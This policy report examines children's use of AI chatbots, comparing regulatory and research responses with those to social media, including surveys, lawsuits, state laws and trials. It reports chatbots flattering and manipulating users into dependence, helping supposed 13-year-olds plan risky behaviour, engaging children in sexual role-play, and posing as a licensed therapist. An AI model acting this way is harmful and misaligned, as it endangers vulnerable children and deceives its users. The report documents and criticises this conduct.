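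Children also had more to lose from an age limit than they would have had in 2006, because their friends were already on the platforms. Haidt describes this as a collective trap, and a law that removes one account in five doesn't free children from it.

Still, the evidence suggests that children stayed more because the checks were weak than because the habit was strong. Most of those who stayed did not have to get around any check. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornography sites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after age checks became compulsory, and those users presumably had habits too. Some of the fall must be people who switched to VPNs, since some providers' subscriptions rose more than tenfold. But it suggests that a late rule can change behaviour if companies enforce it before letting users in.

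The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the law with seatbelts, which took years to become normal, and said in August that the aim was long-term cultural change (MLex, 2026). The survey found faint signs of such change, with fewer children thinking that everyone their age was on social media and fewer parents of 10-to-12-year-olds feeling pressure to give in. The children to watch are those who had no account when the law began. A child who was ten that December will turn 16 in 2031, well after the independent review of the law, which the minister must start by December 2027.

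## 2022 to 2026: children's use of AI chatbots and the first responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years before Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect. The first official response came two months after ChatGPT's release, when Italy's privacy regulator acted against an AI companion app. By late 2026, California had a law on companion chatbots, the US federal government had opened an inquiry, and at least ten states had filed lawsuits.

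### How fast chatbots spread

Chatbots spread quickly partly because children could start using them with little or no sign-up. Facebook and MySpace required a profile, but anyone can use ChatGPT without an account, and Google puts AI answers at the top of its search results. Less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, seven in ten Americans aged 13 to 18 had used some form of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound), according to *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and media. Social networking sites took until 2009, about six years after MySpace began, to reach 73% of American teenagers who went online. Common Sense Media warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the surveys covered different ages and defined "use" differently.

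Recent surveys also disagree, for similar reasons.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US, ages 13–17 | 64% use chatbots |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, ages 9–17 | 67% have used chatbots |
| Common Sense Media, published October 2026 | US, ages 9–17 | 65% have used AI in their free time |
| JED Foundation, published October 2026 | US pupils, ages 9–17 | 90% have used a chatbot |
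| Ofcom, published May 2026 | UK, ages 8–17 | 56% use AI |

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 children in schools. The charity's figure is far above the others. The British figure, from Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), is the lowest, even though the question covered any kind of AI. British children may use AI less, but Ofcom also noticed that many of them didn't distinguish between AI tools, so some may use AI without counting it.

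Three in ten American teenagers use chatbots every day, and roughly one in six use them at least several times a day, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but the limit has not kept younger children off them, just as it did not keep them off Facebook. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that, in Common Sense Media's October survey, 36% of American nine-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. Parents know about only some of this use. About half of the parents of American teenagers say their child uses chatbots, while 64% of teenagers say they use them.

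### Homework, fun and company

Schoolwork and finding information are the main uses. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 American teenagers what they had ever used chatbots for:

| Use | Share of US teenagers |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% |
| Casual conversation | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% |

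One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 59% thought pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a separate survey by Common Sense Media, found that the share using AI for schoolwork had reached 70% by August 2026.

Few children seem to love AI chatbots. Only 11% of the teenagers who use AI told Common Sense Media that they enjoy it "a lot". When the survey asked 9-to-17-year-olds to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Most children appear to treat a chatbot as a tool, like a search engine.

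It is much harder to say how many children use chatbots as friends or confidants. In July 2025, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported the figure in its title, which politicians and journalists still repeat. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). It counted general tools such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them that way, so a teenager who had once joked with ChatGPT could reasonably have said yes.

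Surveys that ask specifically about company or emotional support find lower figures. Ofcom found that 11% of British 8-to-17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend, close to the 12% Pew found for emotional support. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all children surveyed. Between one in nine and one in three children have probably turned to a chatbot for company or comfort. Even the lower figure would mean hundreds of thousands of children in Britain alone.

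Among American children who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't right for their age, and only a third of those children told a trusted adult.

### Italy acts first, under privacy law

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or romantic partner, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said the app posed risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, gave replies unsuitable for children, and had no way of checking ages.

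At the end of March the same authority issued a temporary order against ChatGPT. Its complaints included a data breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information, and the lack of any age check to enforce OpenAI's own minimum of 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after making several changes, including asking them to confirm their age.

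The authority acted quickly, but its remedy was weak. It relied on asking users their age, a check that nine-year-olds had been passing on social platforms for years. The authority had to use data protection law, much as American regulators had used COPPA, so the ChatGPT case dealt mostly with information about users. The Replika order came closer to the harm itself because the authority objected to what the app might say to a child. Two years later the authority fined Replika's developer €5 million and found that its age checks were still deficient.

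### The first deaths to reach court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had already been struggling with his mental health. The claims in her case and similar ones included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She also sued Character.AI's two founders and Google, which had rehired them.

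Section 230 protects companies only from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own software, so a chatbot company has a weaker claim to that protection. Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared to treat them as protected speech at that stage, and let most of the case go ahead.

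Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and with the families in four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The settlement leaves open both the legal question about chatbots' words and the factual question of what part the chatbot played.

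In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said its terms forbid under-18s to use it without a parent's consent. OpenAI had not checked for that consent, which weakens this defence.

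By October 2026 Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that criticised the Meta settlement, had joined other lawyers in filing more than a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California, and the state's courts had combined many of them into one proceeding. That month Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Autumn 2025: Washington, Sacramento and the companies

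Within about three months of the Raine complaint, Congress, a federal agency, California and two leading chatbot companies had all responded.

- On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit their chatbots' harm to children, and how they make money from engagement. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power to study an industry, so the orders accused nobody of breaking the law.
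- On 16 September Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, introduced a bill the next month to ban AI companions for minors.
- On 29 September OpenAI launched parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager and set limits.
- On 13 October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.
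- On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime.

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) describes the law's main requirements. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for conversations about suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they made these referrals. Users who are injured by a violation can sue.

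The law also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors, which repeats the weakness of COPPA's "actual knowledge" test. Few children would see the reminder, because American children who had used AI on the day before Common Sense Media's October survey spent an average of about an hour on it.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which by ITIF's account would have banned companion chatbots for under-18s.

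Character.AI stopped offering its most at-risk users the feature that most of the lawsuits were about, although no law or order required it to. But it had been facing several lawsuits for a year by then, so its decision isn't good evidence that companies will act before they face such pressure.

### OpenAI's teen accounts

OpenAI instead built a restricted version of its product, ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It limits content about suicide and self-harm and blocks romantic or sexual chats, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026). The chatbot is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings, and when teenagers ask for help with homework, it is supposed to help them learn instead of writing their essay.

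OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "emotional overreliance" on the technology as a "really common thing" among young people. In 2025 researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds found that ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it.

OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system uses signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. Adults whom it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie. Parents don't have to switch the protections on, which makes this a better design than Instagram's optional safety tools.

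*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teen version of ChatGPT reaches every under-18 the company "can detect". Detection is harder for new accounts, which have little history to judge by, and harder still for children who use ChatGPT without an account. Children under 13 have no version of their own because officially they are not users.

Meta blocks teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, and the New Mexico judge's order also restricts its chatbots.

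### States sue OpenAI

In May 2026 Pennsylvania announced a suit against Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed mental health professional. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought similar cases against the company. The states coordinated the October complaints but filed them separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in them.

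The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. In their complaints, they cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and safeguards that users could easily get round. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Both claims resemble the states' case against Meta, and again neither depends on how much harm the product does to the average child.

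The complaints cite the chatbot's imitation of human emotion and its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as evidence of manipulation. The states say that OpenAI used both to keep people talking and make them dependent. Much will depend on whether internal documents show that managers kept the flattery because it raised usage, since a model can also learn to flatter because people rated flattering answers highly during training.

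Because nine states are suing in their own courts, the courts may give different answers. All of these were still allegations in October 2026.

### What the rules require

State legislatures have moved fastest. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in August 2026, and named eight states with an approach to crisis referrals similar to California's: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon and Washington. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Utah's HB 452 requires companies to involve licensed therapists in developing mental health chatbots.

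Congress has passed no legislation on the subject. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, reported that several bills had bipartisan support but were far from becoming law, and that the Trump administration regards regulation, especially by individual states, as a threat to America's lead in AI.

| Bill in Congress | Progress | What a chatbot company would have to do |
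|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House in June 2026 | Refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services; by ITIF's reading, also design its service to prevent harm to minors |
| GUARD Act (Hawley's bill) | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | Verify users' ages and keep under-18s off AI companions |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced in April 2026 | Set up family accounts for under-13s with limits on time and memory, give parents controls, and drop targeted advertising |
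| CHAT Act 2.0 | Introduced in July 2026 | Ask users their age, collect a parent's contact details for minors, and apply protective settings to their accounts |

Outside the United States, chatbots mostly come under wider laws.

In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2026 it also requires companies to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Neither rule sets an age limit. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution proposing a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media.

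Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another. It does not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with one user, as most companion chatbots do. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would not cover legal behaviour that worries parents, such as an AI friend discouraging a lonely child from seeing her classmates.

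Australia's rules are the most specific. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companies offering companion chatbots must stop children from having sexual conversations with the chatbots or getting material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and must check users' ages to do so. The codes are separate from the under-16 account limit, which doesn't bar children from using ChatGPT. Platforms enforced that limit loosely in its first year, so the codes' effect will depend on whether chatbot companies check ages more carefully.

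### The case against copying social media rules

ITIF, a Washington think tank that counts technology companies among its funders, thinks legislators are repeating policies that failed for social media. It acknowledges cases in which children took their own lives or severely injured themselves, partly because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and it supports mandatory crisis referrals like California's. But it opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits, warning labels and restrictions on sycophancy.

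ITIF's best argument is about what a ban or time limit would take away. Teenagers use the same chatbot for algebra, for questions they are embarrassed to ask an adult, and sometimes for comfort at night when nobody else is awake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told Huamani and Ortutay that a two-hour cap is harder to justify for a product that also tutors children. ITIF adds that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, and that much of the United States is short of professionals who can provide it. This shows a need for such advice, but not that chatbots meet it safely.

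ITIF complains that many bills fail to separate AI companions, which companies design to simulate a relationship, from general chatbots. It says that the first version of the CHAT Act would have covered Apple's Siri. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but in practice the uses overlap. Nearly two-thirds of the pupils in the JED Foundation's survey used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when they were stressed or lonely. Most of the recent lawsuits concern ChatGPT, a general chatbot, so a law limited to products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that families have sued over.

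ITIF proposes a "child flag" instead of age checks. A parent would enter the child's age group on the child's phone once, and every app and website with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would not have to show identity documents, and the flag would also cover children who use a chatbot without an account. It would not protect children whose parents never switched it on. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

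ITIF also objects that "addiction" is not an accurate medical term for chatbot use, and that research does not show harms comparable to those of cigarettes. Meta made much the same argument about social media. ITIF is right about the state of the research, but ChatGPT has been available for only four years, and long-term studies of children have not had time to produce results.

ITIF's defence of sycophancy is its weakest argument. It cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer flattering models even when the models give them bad advice, and concludes that a ban would remove something users want. The same finding is a reason to worry about children, who would keep returning to the chatbot that misleads them. ITIF's argument that sycophancy is hard to define in a statute is stronger, since what one user considers flattery another considers good manners.

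ITIF wants Congress to fund research on how AI companions affect children before restricting them. The CHATBOT Act includes such a study. California will get some information sooner, because companies must start submitting annual reports in July 2027. But the reports' counts of crisis referrals can't show whether the children who saw them got help.

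## What studies have found about chatbots and young people

There is little research so far on how chatbots affect children. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, the main randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness have enrolled adults and found small effects. Most of the evidence about children comes from surveys, messages they typed, and Reddit posts.

### Trials that gave adults a chatbot

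Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used either voice ended the month less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. Personal topics left people lonelier than a free choice did, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. All of these differences were tiny.

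Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study is correlational, and feeling lonely that month could have led to longer chats.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people are better off without one. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did time with other people, but the researchers noted that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Four of the 11 authors worked for OpenAI. The average participant talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, compared with the hour a day that American children who use AI reported to Common Sense Media.

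Two other trials did have a comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or on relationships with other people, though a trial this small could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. In the other trial, college students texted either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Only texting the peer significantly reduced loneliness, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

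### A trial that took ChatGPT away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design of the Facebook deactivation trials. The researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where adults sign up for paid research, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for lapses.

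Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to make someone in the middle less lonely than about 54% of people. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Time spent working did not change detectably.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that an assistant can reduce contact with people even when nobody uses it for company, because someone who would have asked a relative for a recipe asks ChatGPT instead. About 8% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A pupil who stops asking classmates about homework might lose contact in the same way, though a trial with adults can't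 show that.

The loneliness result is not very secure. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 3% of the time. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and this difference could distort the comparison. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for it and got similar estimates. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

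Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general well-being, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is less harmful than Facebook. They designed their trial of 625 people to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. In a trial of nearly 18,000 people, leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 SD, and Zhao's trial would probably miss an effect that small.

### Companionship and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Overall, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. But people who said companionship was their main reason for using it had lower well-being (a standardised coefficient of −0.48), especially if they used it intensively or confided in it heavily. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship.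 While 12% named companionship as their main reason, 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Surveys that record only the main reason will therefore miss many people who use chatbots partly for company.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots make people lonelier. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, though this was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship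 with chatbots predicts lower well-being, and traces this to less contact with people.

The largest study of children covers 39,761 pupils in Ontario, from about age nine to the end of secondary school, who answered surveys between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. Of these pupils, 57.7% had emotional problems that the researchers classed as serious, compared with 29.2% of those who had not, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The definition of "serious" must be broad if it covers nearly three in ten of the other pupils.

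Serious emotional problems were about twice as common among pupils who used AI for emotional support, but 26% more common after the researchers adjusted for loneliness, schoolwork use and other factors. The adjusted figure is too low if chatbots make pupils lonely, and a single survey can't settle whether they do. The same problem arose in the dispute between Twenge and Orben over social media. The Ottawa researchers present emotional use as a sign of distress and don't claim that it causes distress.

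The JED Foundation's survey of American pupils found the same association, and those who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that unhappy children seek out chatbots and may then feel worse.

### What children type and what parents see

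Maheux also led *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which analysed what 3,363 American under-18s typed into AI apps on their own phones and tablets, rather than relying on their memories. The data came from Aura, a company that sells parents a monitoring app and employs six of the nine authors. The researchers grouped the messages by child, app and day, and classified 42,355 of these groups. Children used AI as a tool in 62% of them. Violence and sexual role-play each appeared in 15%, often together. Both were relatively more common among younger users.

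Heavy users count for far more than others in these figures, which therefore do not mean that 15% of children engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot. The typical child used AI on only four days, while one used it on 247. The sample also leaves out children whose parents do not monitor their phones, and the researchers could not see the chatbots' replies. But children typed the most on days that involved violence, sexual or romantic role-play, or emotional support, so the frequency of these uses understates the attention children give them.

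Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions that software identified as probably written by teenagers. The writers described comfort, practice for real relationships and a chance to explore their identity. They also described emotional dependence, damage to their schoolwork and withdrawal from friends. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The search favoured posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common dependence is. A wider review, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), cites teenagers who tried to stop and failed, and warns that restricting access may not address the loneliness behind such use.

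Parents often notice different things than teenagers do. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companions from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums.

| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
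| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The researchers attribute the differences to what parents can observe. Parents can notice hours of use at night, and explicit messages stand out when they read a chat, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Parents' responses fit this pattern, as 39% of their posts described restricting use and 37% described monitoring it, but only 3% described joining in. Parents may also post mainly after finding something alarming on a child's phone, which would exaggerate the share of posts about sex.

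In a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, many sought mental health advice from chatbots without any adult knowing, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of those who had sought such advice had told nobody.

Even parents who read their child's chats may miss signs of dependence on a chatbot. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents judged a conversation high-risk if it contained a single worrying event, such as a flirtatious remark, while the experts looked for patterns over time. Parental alerts triggered by particular words could have the same weakness as the parents' approach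 and miss an attachment that builds up over months of harmless-looking chats.

### Tests of what chatbots tell minors

Adults have also posed as children to see how chatbots respond. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT warned supposed 13-year-olds about risky behaviour and then helped them plan it. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that safeguards are also inconsistent when testers send chatbots the kind of messages a teenager in a health crisis might write, and that companion products raise particular concern.

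In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reports that Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of normal use, but changed its products after seeing the results. Meta had a point, since testers who press a chatbot hard show what it can do, not how often it does it. But some teenagers press hard too, and even a rare failure affects many children when millions use the product.

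Short tests can also understate the risks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, ran 180 conversations of up to ten prompts with ten AI systems to see how they handled hateful beliefs. About one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, and the risk grew as conversations went on, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. The testers did not pose as children, but a lonely teenager may talk to a chatbot for far longer than ten prompts.

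It is harder to tell whether new safeguards have improved the answers. In October 2025 eSafety, the Australian regulator, demanded information from four AI companion companies and found that none had robust age checks. Character.AI then introduced age checks in Australia, where it has also removed chat for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai put its companion chats behind a subscription, and Nomi promised further checks. These steps affect who can use a companion, but they don't show that the answers have become safer for a child who still gets in. Researchers would have to test that by sending the same messages before and after a change, and OpenAI's teen version would be a good place to try it.

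### Schoolwork

Far more children use chatbots for homework than for company, so their effects on learning could matter more overall than their effects as companions. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites a large field experiment with high school maths pupils. An ordinary chatbot helped pupils with practice problems, but after they lost access to it they did worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

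Better homework is therefore poor evidence that a pupil has learned more. OpenAI's teen version resembles the chatbot that gave hints. Its benefit will depend on whether pupils choose it for homework over chatbots that give them the answer.

One experiment in one subject can't show how years of use affect a child's reading, writing or judgement. The same review suggests, as a hypothesis, that people who repeatedly hand planning and decisions to a chatbot lose confidence in their own judgement.

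### Evidence of benefit

In a six-week trial, 486 American undergraduates got either an AI app designed to support well-being or a place on a waiting list. Those with the app reported more positive feelings, greater resilience and less loneliness. This is better evidence than users' opinions, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make any app look good. The app was also built specifically to support well-being, unlike ChatGPT or Character.AI.

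Among young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice, 92% told the RAND researchers that the advice was somewhat or very helpful. Their satisfaction matters, but it doesn't show that the advice was good, because people also prefer flattering models that give them bad advice. In the Reddit posts, teenagers valued a companion that was always available and did not judge them, and some said it had eased their depression.

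The children with the most to gain from chatbots may also be the most exposed to harm. *Me, myself & AI* (2025), a report by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, found that vulnerable children in particular were using chatbots as companions, some because they had nobody else to talk to. For those children, it may be fairest to compare a chatbot with no help at all. The trial in which students texted a random peer suggests that contact with peers is another option, since it reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. Schools could arrange similar contact, although the students in the trial were not isolated children in crisis.

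### Compared with social media after four years

In early 2008, when Facebook was four years old, Boyd and Ellison had just pointed out the lack of experiments and long-term studies of social networks. The American task force on internet safety was about to review research on predators, most of it done before social networks existed. The trial that paid people to leave Facebook before an American election ran in 2018, 14 years after the site's launch. Zhao and colleagues began the equivalent trial for AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot researchers could start with study designs that had taken more than a decade to develop for social media.

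Researchers have made less progress with children. The evidence that emotional use of chatbots harms teenagers is correlational, as the evidence on social media and depression was in 2011, though researchers now describe its limits more carefully than the paediatricians who wrote about "Facebook depression" did. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews randomised trials of chatbots as a treatment or health aid for adolescents and young adults. Such trials provide little evidence about a 13-year-old who talks every night to a chatbot playing the part of a boyfriend. Even trials of treatment are difficult to run with young patients. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese trial that the researchers had to end early.

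The trials described here lasted between two and six weeks, and the one-year study followed adults. A child who starts using chatbots at nine may use them throughout adolescence, and researchers have not yet had time to follow children for that long.

The products also change faster than researchers can publish. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, midway through the Ontario surveys. The Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues collected run from January 2023 to July 2026, and many of the teenagers in them were describing chats that the service no longer offers to under-18s.

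That change could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost the chats, with 18-year-olds, who kept them, much as Korean researchers tested the midnight gaming curfew. They would need data from before November 2025 and would have to check how many 17-year-olds lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

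## Why the delay happened, and which of its causes apply to AI

Facebook launched in early 2004 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows how many years after each launch comparable responses came from researchers, companies, officials and courts. For Instagram's teen accounts, the count starts at Instagram's launch in 2010.

| Response | Social platforms | Years after launch | Chatbots | Years after launch |
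|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House passes a child-safety bill | Online predators, July 2006 | 2½ | KIDS Act, June 2026 | 3½ |
| National association of doctors or psychologists issues a warning | US paediatricians, March 2011 | 7 | US psychologists, by August 2025 | Under 3 |
| Company launches accounts for teenagers | Instagram, 2024 | 14 | ChatGPT, August 2026 | Almost 4 |
| Researchers pay people to give up the product | Facebook, 2018 | 14 | AI assistants, 2026 | 3½ |
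| A group of US states sues | Meta, October 2023 | Almost 20 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Almost 4 |
| A law on the product takes effect | Australia, December 2025 | Almost 22 | California, January 2026 | 3 |
| A jury finds against a company | New Mexico and Los Angeles, March 2026 | 22 | None yet | – |

Most responses to chatbots came within 3 or 4 years, while most responses to social platforms took 7 to 22 years. Counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over, would shorten the longer delays by only two years. Italy acted against the companion app Replika even sooner, but it did so under privacy law, which the table omits for both technologies.

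Children also took up chatbots much faster than social media, so the warnings about each came at about the same stage of adoption. When the paediatricians published their report in 2011, nearly three-quarters of American teenagers who went online had been on social networking sites for about two years. The American Psychological Association had issued its advisory on teenagers and AI by August 2025, when Bernstein's *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* quoted its concern that chatbots could displace real relationships. By then roughly two-thirds of American teenagers were using chatbots.

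The first row shows the opposite pattern. The House voted on online predators only two and a half years after Facebook's launch, because the danger of a stranger approaching a child was easy to understand. Legislators have moved quickly on both technologies when they feared a crime or a death. The long delays mostly involved harms that build up gradually.

### Research that starts late and lacks company data

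Research on social media began late, and companies kept most of the useful data. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, described this as a problem that now extends to AI. J. Nathan Matias runs a lab at Cornell University that studies technology and the public. By the University of Cambridge's account, he and Orben see a cycle with four steps:

1. A company releases a product to millions of people and spends too little on researching its safety.
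2. Scientists at universities and charities take on the work, with a fraction of the company's money and little of its data.
3. They can't produce good evidence about cause and effect in time.
4. Governments find it harder to regulate without that evidence, so companies have even less reason to pay for safety research.

A review of 126 studies of adolescents' social media use and risky behaviour found that only five of the 235 measures of use drew on recorded data, according to the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025). Most of the others relied on teenagers' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate their phone use. In one study, the link between "problematic" phone use and poor mental health shrank considerably when researchers replaced the questionnaire with time recorded by an app.

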